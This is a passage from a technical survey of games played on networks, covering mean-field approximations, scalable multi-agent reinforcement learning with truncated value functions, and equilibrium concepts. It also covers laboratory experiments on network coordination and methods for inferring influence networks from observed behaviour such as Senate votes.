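| | Very large ring | Mean-field limit |
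|---|---|---|
| Variance of final position | 0.594 | 0.5 |
| Cost per player in equilibrium | 0.395 | 0.347 |
| Cost per player if all cooperate | 0.368 | 0.347 |

Adding players to the ring doesn't close these gaps. On the ring, the cost is about 7% higher under selfish play than under cooperation, while in the mean-field limit the two costs are equal.

The mean-field plan can still be reasonable advice on a sparse network. Under this plan, a player watches only its own position and steers back towards the starting point. Lacker and Soret proved that, on any network, a player with d neighbours can gain at most about 0.87/√d by abandoning it, for the same parameter values. A direct calculation gives an exact gain of 1/(16d):

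| Neighbours | Guaranteed maximum gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.087 | 0.0006 |

On the ring, a player who follows the plan has a cost of about 0.47 and could reduce it by only 7%, even though the plan relies on an inaccurate estimate of how spread out the players will be in equilibrium.

In a random network where every pair is linked with the same probability, some players may have few neighbours even if the average degree is high. The guarantee covers every player if the expected degree stays above log N by some fixed factor. For a million players, log N is about 13.8. With an expected degree of 20, probably no player has exactly one neighbour, but with 10, about 450 players do. If only the average gain has to be small, an expected degree that grows without limit is enough, however slowly it grows.

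Two randomly chosen players also become nearly independent in both regimes. When everyone has many neighbours, this is because each player has little influence on any other, and when everyone has few, it is because two random players are probably far apart, though neighbours remain correlated. The share of players who end up in any given range of positions is therefore predictable.

Lacker and Soret could describe the sparse limit only through ever larger finite games. They suggested defining the game directly on the infinite network, but doubted that this would be simpler, since infinitely many players would still respond to each other. Neuman and Tuschmann later defined such a game and proved convergence to it. Their result also covers random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Lacker and Soret's exact solution does not, because such a network almost never looks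 the same from every player. But the newer result requires contraction. Neuman and Tuschmann also hold the other players' plans fixed when one player deviates, whereas players in Lacker and Soret's game react to each other's current positions, so a deviation changes what others do later.

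## Learning agents whose local states change over time

If actions in a graphical game have lasting effects, a player's future can depend on everyone in the network, even though players affect only their neighbours in each period. A person who catches an infection this week may infect a neighbour next week, who may infect someone else the week after.

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, studied players of this kind, which they call agents, that learn from experience. Each agent has a local state, such as a queue of data packets or the number of cars waiting at a junction. In each period it chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on its own state and action. The probabilities of its next state depend on its action, its current state and its neighbours' current states:

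P(s′ | s, a) = P_1(s′_1 | s_N(1), a_1) × … × P_n(s′_n | s_N(n), a_n),

where s_N(i) stands for the states of agent i and its neighbours. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each of its local states.

In one of their examples, each person is healthy or infected and chooses whether to take precautions. Suppose an infected neighbour passes on the disease with probability 0.4 per period, or 0.1 if the person takes precautions. A healthy person with two infected neighbours then stays healthy with probability 0.6² = 0.36 without precautions and 0.9² = 0.81 with them. The reward is 1 for being healthy, minus the cost of any precautions.

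If each agent pursues its own reward, the setting is a networked Markov game. Qu and colleagues study the cooperative version, in which all agents try to maximise the average reward across the network.

### Truncating the value function

The value function Q_i(s, a) is agent i's expected total discounted reward from now on if the network is in state s, the agents choose actions a, and they then follow their current policies. A reward t periods ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

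Agent i's reward next period depends on its neighbours' current states, and its reward the period after depends on the current states of agents two steps away. Influence moves one step per period and eventually reaches every agent in a connected network. An exact table for Q_i therefore needs an entry for every combination of all the agents' states and actions. With n agents, each with two states and two actions, the table has 4^n entries, or about 1.6 × 10^60 for 100 agents.

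The delay also makes an approximation possible. Agents more than κ steps away can't affect agent i's reward until κ + 1 periods from now. If rewards lie between 0 and r, all the rewards from then on are worth at most

r(γ^(κ+1) + γ^(κ+2) + …) = rγ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

Agent i can therefore keep a table only for agents within κ steps, with an error no larger than this. The error still falls at rate γ if agents can see their neighbours' states when they act, according to *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024).

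On a ring with κ = 2, the table covers five agents and has 4^5 = 1,024 entries, however long the ring is. On a square grid with the same κ, the table covers 13 agents. The last column gives the error bound as a share of the highest possible value, r/(1 − γ).

| κ | Entries on a ring | Entries on a square grid | Maximum error if γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1,024 | 49% |
| 2 | 1,024 | about 67 million | 34% |
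| 3 | 16,384 | about 10^15 | 24% |

These bounds are pessimistic, because they allow a distant change to swing every later reward from its minimum to its maximum. In many systems, an agent's state gradually stops depending on the network's initial state. Qu and colleagues show that if this dependence shrinks by a factor μ each period, the error falls like ρ^κ with ρ = γμ. With γ = 0.7 and μ = 0.5, each extra step reduces the bound by 65% instead of 30%.

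### Learning from local data

Qu and colleagues' algorithm, Scalable Actor Critic, doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. It repeats four steps:

1. The agents keep their policies fixed and act for many periods.
2. In each period, every agent observes the states and actions of those within κ steps. It adjusts the table entry for the situation it has just left towards the reward it received plus γ times the entry for the new situation.
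3. Each agent adds up the value estimates of all agents within κ steps, because its actions may help or harm them. From these totals it estimates how a small change in its policy would affect the shared reward.
4. Each agent changes its policy slightly in the direction that should raise the shared reward.

Agents must communicate during training, but afterwards each acts on its own state alone.

Step 2 treats the nearby agents as the whole network. Qu and colleagues proved that the resulting policies still approach a stationary point, up to an error of order ρ^(κ+1). At a stationary point, small policy changes hardly affect the shared reward, but a better policy may exist.

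Their bound on training time can grow exponentially with the number of agents within κ steps, because the agents must visit every local situation often enough to learn its value. With 1,024 situations, at least one occurs in no more than one period in 1,024 on average. In a complete network, all agents are within one step of each other, so truncation does not reduce the number of situations even at κ = 1.

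In *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replace each table with a weighted sum of a few features of the local situation. A larger κ then reduces the truncation error, but the same number of features has to summarise more agents. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) also separates how far an agent sees when it acts from how far its value estimate reaches, and the second distance must be at least one step longer.

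### Three different goals

Research on networked agents has three goals that are easy to confuse: maximising a shared reward, reaching a Nash equilibrium among self-interested agents, and reaching a correlated equilibrium. In the infection example, agents who share a reward take precautions partly to protect their neighbours, while self-interested agents consider only their own health and costs. In step 3 of the algorithm, a self-interested agent would use only its own value estimate.

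Agents that share a reward but learn separately may not find the best outcome. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two agents and a single state. The agents earn 2 if both choose action a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. If each starts out choosing a with probability below 1/3, each does better by choosing it less often, so both end up choosing b. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it earns only half the best possible reward.

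Learning can even stop at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium if an agent can't see a state that matters. In another of their examples, the first agent chooses left or right, which moves the second agent between three positions in a row. The reward is 1 when the second agent is at either end, but the first agent can't see where it is. If the first agent chooses each direction half the time, the average reward is 2/3. By symmetry, the slope of the average reward is zero there, so a learner that follows the slope may stop, although always choosing left would earn 1 in the long run. Choosing evenly is the worst fixed policy, so random errors in the slope estimates would probably push a learner away from it.

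Zhang and colleagues proved that a large enough bonus for random behaviour removes such traps, but the agents then maximise a different objective. If the bonus in the two-agent example is the entropy of each agent's policy, measured with natural logarithms, the only optimum has each agent choosing *a* with probability about 0.80. They earn 1.33 on average, which is better than 1 but well short of 2.

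### Coordination graphs

Agents that share a reward can avoid the first trap by choosing their actions jointly. Garrido-Merchán matches graphical games with coordination graphs, a reinforcement-learning model in which the total value is a sum of local terms that each depend on a few agents' actions. A factored Markov decision process similarly splits the state into variables that each depend on only a few others.

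On a chain, the agents can find the best joint action by passing messages from one end to the other. The first agent works out its best action for each action of the second and sends the second the resulting values. The second adds these to the term it shares with the third and does the same for each of the third's actions, and so on. The last agent picks the action with the highest total, and the agents pass their choices back along the chain. With 20 agents and five actions each, this takes 19 × 25 = 475 operations, whereas checking every joint action would mean evaluating about 9.5 × 10^13 of them.

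On networks with cycles, the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with a measure related to treewidth. The max-plus method needs less computation but gives approximate answers. Both methods rely on the value being a sum of local terms. Garrido-Merchán warns that a learned value function usually isn't such a sum unless its design forces it to be, and that constraint limits the values it can represent. Finding the highest total also doesn't solve the problem for self-interested agents, because some may prefer to deviate.

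### Networked Markov potential games

If responses are a contraction, as in Neuman and Tuschmann's games, self-interested agents have a single Nash equilibrium that they can approximate locally. In general Markov games, even approximate equilibria are intractable to find in stationary policies, which depend on the current state but not on the time. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) notes that this intractability extends to coarse correlated equilibria, which are easy to find in one-shot games. Guarantees for self-interested learners therefore require games with further structure.

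An ordinary Markov potential game has a single potential function, which tracks changes in policy instead of single actions. In *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) let each agent have its own potential function, which only has to track policy changes by agents within a fixed number of steps of it in the network.

An example is a commuting game. In each period, a commuter incurs a fixed cost for time, whether it waits or moves. Moving adds a cost equal to the number of commuters on the same road, including itself. Two commuters are neighbours if they could ever be in the same place before reaching their destinations. In a city centre, this could make nearly everyone neighbours.

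Each commuter improves its own expected reward using a value estimate based on nearby agents. Zhou and colleagues measure how much an agent could gain by deviating, averaged over the whole learning process. With exact slopes, the bound on this average gain falls in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of policy updates. With slopes estimated from experience, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. Some error remains in both cases because each potential function covers only part of the network. When slopes are estimated, truncation and imperfect value estimates add to this error.

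The main bound is much weaker for large networks than it first appears. It contains the size of the largest neighbourhood instead of the number of agents, but it also contains a factor D, which is 1 divided by the lowest discounted frequency with which the network visits any overall state. With two states per agent, n agents have 2^n overall states, so D is at least 2^n, which is over a million for 20 agents. The proof also assumes that all agents follow the same learning rule.

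### Zero-sum networks with changing states

In one-shot zero-sum polymatrix games, the players' marginal action distributions in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* extends this result to games with a common state that every player observes. The players' payoffs must sum to zero in every state, and each player's payoff must be a sum of separate terms for that player's links, even after including the value of future states.

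This second requirement is restrictive because everyone's future depends on the next state, so a player who can influence it affects everyone and must be everyone's neighbour. In a ring of four or more players, no player neighbours all the others, so nobody can influence the state. The infection model, where each agent helps determine its neighbours' states, doesn't meet the requirement.

One example that does fit is a model in which every country trades with every other and chooses how much to spend. When the world economy is strong, a country gains from each partner that spends more than it does and loses to each that spends less. When the economy is weak, the reverse holds. On each link, one country's gain is the other's loss, so the payoffs add up to zero apart from a fixed benefit from trade. Random events and the spending of a few powerful countries change the state of the economy.

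Suppose the players are in an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. If each player instead randomises independently, keeping its own action frequencies in each state, they are in a Nash equilibrium with an error of at most (n + 1)ε/(1 − γ). With ten players and γ = 0.9, this is 110ε, so the bound is useful only if ε is very small. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves a similar result for games where one player controls the next state, and that player can differ from state to state.

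Finding a coarse correlated equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard unless the network is a star. The proof for three players who are all neighbours starts with a hard two-player game in which the players take turns. It adds a third player who has no choices to make and whose payoff offsets the other two players' combined payoff, which makes the game zero-sum without changing the first two players' incentives. On a star, players who respond to estimates of each other's past behaviour converge to a stationary Nash equilibrium.

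If policies can also depend on the date, an algorithm can work backwards from a final period and solve a zero-sum network game for each state. Requiring the same behaviour whenever a state recurs makes the problem difficult.

### Experiments

Qu and colleagues first tested their method on a line of eight agents with γ = 0.7. Only the agent at one end earned a reward, and it needed a chain of favourable states along the line to keep earning it. The gap between the learned and best policies shrank roughly exponentially until κ = 4, although it was already small at κ = 1. They say the improvement stopped partly because larger tables are harder to train.

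They then simulated 36 wireless users on a six-by-six grid, who had to send packets before a deadline. If two users sent to the same access point at once, both transmissions failed. The learned policies did better than a version of ALOHA, a standard protocol in which users send at random, even though the ALOHA users knew each access point's success rate and the learners didn't. Agents with κ = 1 or 2 also beat independent learners (κ = 0), but κ = 2 was only slightly better than κ = 1.

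In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiment, each machine was either healthy or faulty and could undergo costly maintenance. Its health also depended on its neighbours' health and recent maintenance. The networks were paths of 8 to 64 machines and square grids of 9 to 64, and each run had 3,000 training steps.

With 16 features, machines on paths earned an average of 0.676 each with κ = 1, but only 0.392 with κ = 3. On grids, they earned about 0.058 with either κ = 2 or κ = 3. With 32 features on paths and 64 on grids, they earned about 0.676 for every κ from 1 to 3, so looking more than one step away (κ > 1) never clearly helped.

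Full tables did much worse, earning at most 0.369 on paths and about 0.058 on grids. Each machine has eight combinations of health, previous action and current action, so a table for κ = 3 on a path has 8^7, or about two million, entries. A run of 3,000 steps can visit very few of them.

Neither study included a mean-field learner, which *Distributed scalable coupled policy algorithm for networked multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes as responding to its neighbours' average behaviour. The results therefore support using some local information rather than none, but they don't show that an agent needs to track its neighbours individually.

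### When truncation fails

The discount factor alone does little to limit the error when agents care about the distant future. To guarantee an error of at most 1% of the highest possible value, κ must be 12 if γ = 0.7 but 458 if γ = 0.99. Small tables can still work when γ = 0.99 if local states quickly stop depending on the past.

Without discounting, the coupling between agents has to be weak. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) shows that, although such problems are intractable in the worst case, a large class of them has the necessary decay. For each agent, the condition adds up how much each neighbour's state, and the agent's own state and action, can change the probabilities of that agent's next state. If the total is at most some ρ < 1 for every agent, the truncation error falls like ρ^κ.

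In the infection example on a ring, with a recovery probability of 0.5, each of the two neighbours can change a person's infection probability by up to 0.4, and the person's own state and action can change it by up to 0.5. The total is 1.3, so the condition fails. If the infection probability per infected neighbour is only 0.1, the total is 0.7 and the condition holds.

Truncation can work badly when the condition fails, though failure doesn't prove that it will. Suppose each agent on a long path copies the previous agent's state every period, and the first agent's state is random. Each state then reaches the agent 50 steps along the path unchanged, 50 periods later. If future rewards count as much as current ones, the error doesn't shrink as κ grows until the table covers every agent further back.

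If a hidden link makes a neighbour of an agent that appears to be ten steps away, that agent can affect rewards from the next period onwards. With κ = 2 and γ = 0.7, this raises the maximum error from 34% to 70% of the highest value.

Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Meets Locality*, developed a method for learning which of the neighbours' variables matter. An agent starts with the variables that affect its own reward, then adds the variables that influenced those one period earlier, and repeats this for κ steps. Discarding the rest at most doubles the bound on the truncation error. Their agents also adapt to new conditions from a few trial runs and did better on two benchmarks than agents that learned from scratch. The method chooses only among the variables of known neighbours, so it can remove unnecessary links but can't find missing ones.

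## Laboratory play, and inferring the network from behaviour

Simulated agents follow the learning rules researchers give them, but people may not play an equilibrium. Laboratory experiments can test whether they do, because experimenters choose the network and payoffs. Outside the laboratory, researchers often see only people's actions and have to infer the network from those.

### Small networks with known payoffs

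Charness, Feri and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, paid 580 participants in Innsbruck to play two games in which each player chose to be active or inactive. The game of substitutes was the shared-good game with its payoffs multiplied by 100, where being active meant providing the good. In the game of complements, inactive players earned 50 points and active players earned 33.33 for each active neighbour, so a player earned more by being active only if at least two neighbours were active.

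The first experiment used three networks of five players. One was the path A, B, C, D, E. The second added a link between B and D, which made a triangle of B, C and D. The third was a tree in which B was linked to A, C and D, and D was also linked to E. Participants played 40 rounds, and the experimenters formed new groups of five each round from fixed pools of ten.

When participants knew the network and their position, the game of substitutes had several pure equilibria, some with two active players and some with three. In all three networks, participants settled on the one in which A, C and E are active, and 87.6% of choices matched it. The share of groups in which all five players followed it rose from 37% in the first 20 rounds to 68% in the last 20.

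The group earns 350 points in total in this equilibrium, compared with 400 in those with two active players, but mistakes disrupt it less. On the path, if A, C or E stops providing, only that player goes without the good. If B and D are the active players and B stops, A goes without too, and may start providing. Charness and colleagues cite a theorem by Boncinelli and Pin that when players occasionally make mistakes, best-shot games spend most of their time in equilibria with as many active players as possible, such as this one. B and D also earn more when the other three provide, so both have a reason to wait for that.

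With complements, the path and the tree have only one pure equilibrium, in which nobody is active, and 96.1% of choices fitted it. The triangle network has another equilibrium, in which B, C and D are all active. Each then earns 67 points instead of 50, but a player who is active alone earns nothing. If the other two decide independently, each must be active with a probability of at least 0.75 for joining them to be worthwhile. B, C and D were active 74% of the time. Activity stayed high in three of the four pools of participants, but in the fourth it fell to 11% in the last ten rounds.

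In other sessions, participants knew only how many neighbours they had and how likely each network was. The game of substitutes then has a single equilibrium, in which players with one neighbour are active and those with three are inactive. Players with two are active only if the triangle network is likely, because their neighbours are then more likely to be well connected and therefore inactive. Participants with two neighbours were active 28% of the time when the triangle network had a 20% chance, and 60% when it had an 80% chance. Overall, 84% to 88% of choices fitted the equilibrium.

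Uncertainty did more damage to the game of complements, although an equilibrium with activity exists in every row of this table:

| Chance of the triangle network | Activity with two neighbours | Activity with three neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| 95% | 67.9% | 75.7% |
| 80% | 31.0% | 51.0% |

These are averages over all 40 rounds. Activity declined over time in both uncertain cases, and at 80% it had almost disappeared by the end. Charness and colleagues conclude that even a 5% doubt can undo coordination. The evidence is thin, because activity collapsed in two of four pools at 95%, compared with one of four when participants were certain.

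More links can also help people reach the better of two equilibria. In networks of 20 players, participants knew the network's structure and how many neighbours they had, but not their position in it. Everyone with two or more neighbours could profit from being active if the others were active too. With 20 links, play drifted towards inactivity in two of three sessions. With 27 links, participants with three or four neighbours were almost always active, and those with two were active about 90% of the time.

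Whether a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other may matter too. Charness and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus in which everyone had two neighbours. Closed groups of three quickly settled on the convention with the higher payoff, while people on a ring of eight ended up with the safer, risk-dominant one. The result on the ring agrees with the theory that risk-dominant actions spread easily there.

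### Colouring and consensus

*An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006) tested a harder task. Each of 38 students controlled one position in a network and tried to choose a colour that differed from all their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes, could switch at any time, and had only as many colours as a solution required. Over two sessions with 55 students, they solved 31 of 38 trials, half of those within 44 seconds.

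| Network | Colours | Average distance between players | Trials solved | Average time (unsolved = 300 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 9.8 | 5 of 6 | 144 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 |
| Ring with two highly connected leaders | 2 | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 |
| Network with hubs, sparser | 3 | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 |
| Network with hubs, denser | 4 | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 |

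A ring shows why distance matters. If two neighbours have the same colour and one of them switches, that player clashes with the neighbour on the other side, so the conflict has only moved one step. Two conflicts disappear when they meet, and extra links can shorten the distance between them.

Best responses alone don't guarantee a solution. Suppose each student is paid for having no conflict, and a ring has two conflicts far apart. A student in conflict has one neighbour of each colour, so switching gains nothing, and the profile is a pure equilibrium even though four students earn nothing. Students often escaped such situations by accepting a temporary loss. Excluding possible slow reactions, the logs contain 181 cases in which a student with no conflict deliberately created one.

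A simple computer rule predicted people's performance poorly. The rule picks a random player in conflict and switches that player to an unused colour, or to a random colour if none is unused. It needed about 380 colour changes on the plain ring and 8,300 with 20 extra links, whereas students did better with the extra links.

Six of the seven failures were on networks with hubs, but the networks' shape wasn't the only cause. These networks also needed more colours, and four of the six failures happened when students could see the entire network. When students had only local information, they solved six of eight trials on these networks. Seeing the entire network helped on the rings, where the alternating pattern is obvious.

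The effect of a network's shape also depends on the task. *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus* (Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik, 2010) reports an experiment in which 36 students attempted both colouring and consensus on the same 18 networks. In consensus, everyone had to choose the same one of nine colours. The experimenters made the networks from a chain of six close-knit groups of six by replacing some links within groups with random ones. Students solved all 18 colouring trials and 17 of the 18 consensus trials within three minutes. More random links made consensus easier and colouring harder. In the consensus trials with few random links, each group soon agreed on a colour, and students spent most of the time settling differences between groups. In theory, cohesive groups also slow the spread of a convention.

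A well-connected minority can decide what a group agrees on. Kearns, Judd and colleagues paid 36 students only if they all agreed on red or blue within a minute, but some earned more from red and others from blue (*Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, 2009). In 27 of the 81 trials, the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected students preferred one colour and everyone else preferred the other. The group agreed in 24 of these trials, always on the well-connected minority's colour.

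In both consensus experiments, and in one of the two sessions of the 2006 colouring experiment, students' pay depended on what the whole network achieved. These experiments test how people cope with local information, but they are not strictly graphical games, because a distant player's choice could directly change everyone's payment. The experiment by Charness and colleagues tests the theory more closely, since its payoffs depended only on neighbours.

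### Fitting a game to observed actions

Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, start with a record of actions and look for a game that could explain it. They know neither the payoffs nor the links. They assume a linear influence game, a model that Irfan and Ortiz had introduced. Each player chooses +1 or −1, such as voting yes or no, and player i's payoff is

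x_i · (Σ_j w_ij·x_j − b_i).

The weight w_ij measures how player j's action influences player i, and is zero if there is no link from j to i. Player i prefers +1 when the weighted sum of the others' actions is above the threshold b_i, and −1 when the sum is below. A positive weight makes i want to copy j, and a negative one makes i want to do the opposite.

The shared-good game on the path A, B, C has the same best responses as one of these games in which +1 means providing and every weight between neighbours is −1. The thresholds are 0 for A and C and 1 for B, so B provides only when neither A nor C does.

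Honorio and Ortiz treat each observation as a noisy draw from the game's pure equilibria. With probability q, the observed profile is one of the equilibria, all equally likely. Otherwise it is one of the remaining profiles, also equally likely. If n players have E pure equilibria, a profile's probability is therefore

- q/E if it is an equilibrium;
- (1 − q)/(2^n − E) if it is not.

The best game is the one that gives the observed data the highest probability. Making every observation an equilibrium isn't enough, because a game whose weights and thresholds are all zero does that whatever the data. Its players are indifferent between their actions, so every profile is an equilibrium. If 90% of observations of A, B and C are split evenly between the two equilibria of the shared-good game, a game with exactly those equilibria can give each a probability of 0.45, while the zero-weight game gives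 each only 0.125.

Counting the equilibria of a large game is hard. Honorio and Ortiz proved that linear influence games have few equilibria with high probability, so they concentrate on making the observed profiles equilibria. One of their methods runs a separate logistic regression for each player, which predicts that player's action from everyone else's. It minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(−payoff))

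over the observations, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The first part is small when the player's observed action has a high payoff. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a sparse network. The running time is polynomial in the number of players.

Honorio and Ortiz applied this method to votes in the US Senate from 2007 to 2009, with each of the 100 senators as a player. Most of the inferred influence ran within parties, and the Republicans were more tightly connected than the Democrats. Barack Obama, John McCain, Hillary Clinton and Joe Biden influenced few others directly, which Honorio and Ortiz suggest was because these senators were busy running for president. *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2016) reports that the most influential senators in related work by Irfan and Ortiz closely resembled the "gang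 of six" who negotiated over the national debt ceiling in 2011.

These results are plausible, but there is no independent record of who influenced whom to check them against. The model also treats every vote as a draw from the same game, although a senator's reasons for supporting a bill depend on its contents. Honorio and Ortiz say that the inferred links should not be taken for the true ones.

### Different networks with the same equilibria

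More data would not remove this uncertainty, because different games can have the same pure equilibria. In the shared-good game on the path, either B provides alone in equilibrium or A and C both provide. Suppose instead that A and C want to copy each other, and B wants to do the opposite of A. The equilibria are the same two profiles, but A and C are linked and neither responds to B. Under Honorio and Ortiz's model, any given set of observations has the same probability in both games.

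Honorio and Ortiz reply that they want to predict stable behaviour, and the equilibria are enough for that. They can find, for instance, a small group of senators whose votes leave only one equilibrium for everyone else. The links matter, however, if an outsider forces a player to act. If a law made B provide, A and C would stop providing in the first game. In the second game, B's action doesn't affect A and C, so they could both provide or both hold back.

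Ghoshal and Honorio therefore ask how many observations are needed to recover the set of equilibria, without trying to recover the links. In 2016 they proved that the logistic regressions succeed with high probability if the number of observations is proportional to log n times a polynomial in k, the maximum in-degree. *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (Ghoshal and Honorio, 2017) extended this to other kinds of noise and reduced the requirement to k² log n in some cases, but the bound is k⁴ log n if a fixed share of observations are equilibria.

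They also proved that no method can always succeed with fewer than about k log n observations. A rough count shows why. With n = 100 players and k = 5 influences on each, there are about 72 million possible sets of influences per player, and it takes about 26 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. Each observation provides only one such answer per player, which is the action that player took.

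Both the upper and lower bounds grow with log n, which only doubles when the number of players n rises from 100 to 10,000. Doubling the in-degree k doubles the lower bound but multiplies the upper bound, the number of observations that guarantees success, by 4 or 16.

The guarantee requires every player to strictly prefer its action in every equilibrium, since otherwise a tiny error in the weights could remove an equilibrium. It also requires enough noise that players occasionally depart from equilibrium. If A, B and C always played one of their two equilibria, A's and C's actions would always match, and the regression for B could not identify which of them mattered.

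### Influence or similarity

Two senators may vote alike because one follows the other, or because they have similar views. The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty in 1993, now known as the reflection problem. Suppose a pupil's hours of study depend on four things:

hours = α + β × (friends' average hours) + γ × (own background) + δ × (friends' average background).

Here "background" is something measurable, such as parents' years of education. β measures the influence of friends' behaviour, and δ the direct effect of having friends with a certain background. In a large class where everyone affects everyone, one can average this equation over the class and substitute the result back, which gives

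hours = α/(1 − β) + γ × (own background) + [(βγ + δ)/(1 − β)] × (class average background).

The data determine only three numbers, but the model has four unknowns. For example, if γ = 1, the last coefficient is 1 both when β = 0.5 and δ = 0 and when β = 0 and δ = 1. In the first case, persuading one pupil to study more would lead others to study more, while in the second it would affect nobody else. With suitable values of α, both cases would produce the same data.

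Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin showed in 2009 that a network can solve this problem if some people have friends who are not friends with each other. On the path A, B, C, C's background can affect A's hours only by changing how much B studies. Suppose C's background rises by 1. In the first case, B studies 1/3 more and A studies 1/6 more, and dividing A's change by B's gives β = 0.5. In the second case, B studies 1/2 more and A's hours don't change, so β = 0.

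Pupils may also study alike because they share a good teacher. If a teacher affects everyone in a network equally, researchers can remove that effect by comparing pupils only within the network. They can still measure pupils' influence on each other if, for example, some pupils are at least three steps apart.

This method needs a reliable list of links, whereas Honorio and Ortiz's method is meant to work without one. This method can also fail if people choose friends who resemble them in ways the data don't record. If studious pupils seek each other out, C's background may be related to A's diligence even though C has no effect on A.

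Experimenters can avoid that last problem by assigning people to network positions at random. Judd and colleagues did this before every trial, so similar students were no more likely than others to be neighbours. They measured a student's influence by how quickly neighbours adopted the colour the student had just chosen. In the colouring trials, influence varied between students more than chance or their positions in the network could explain.
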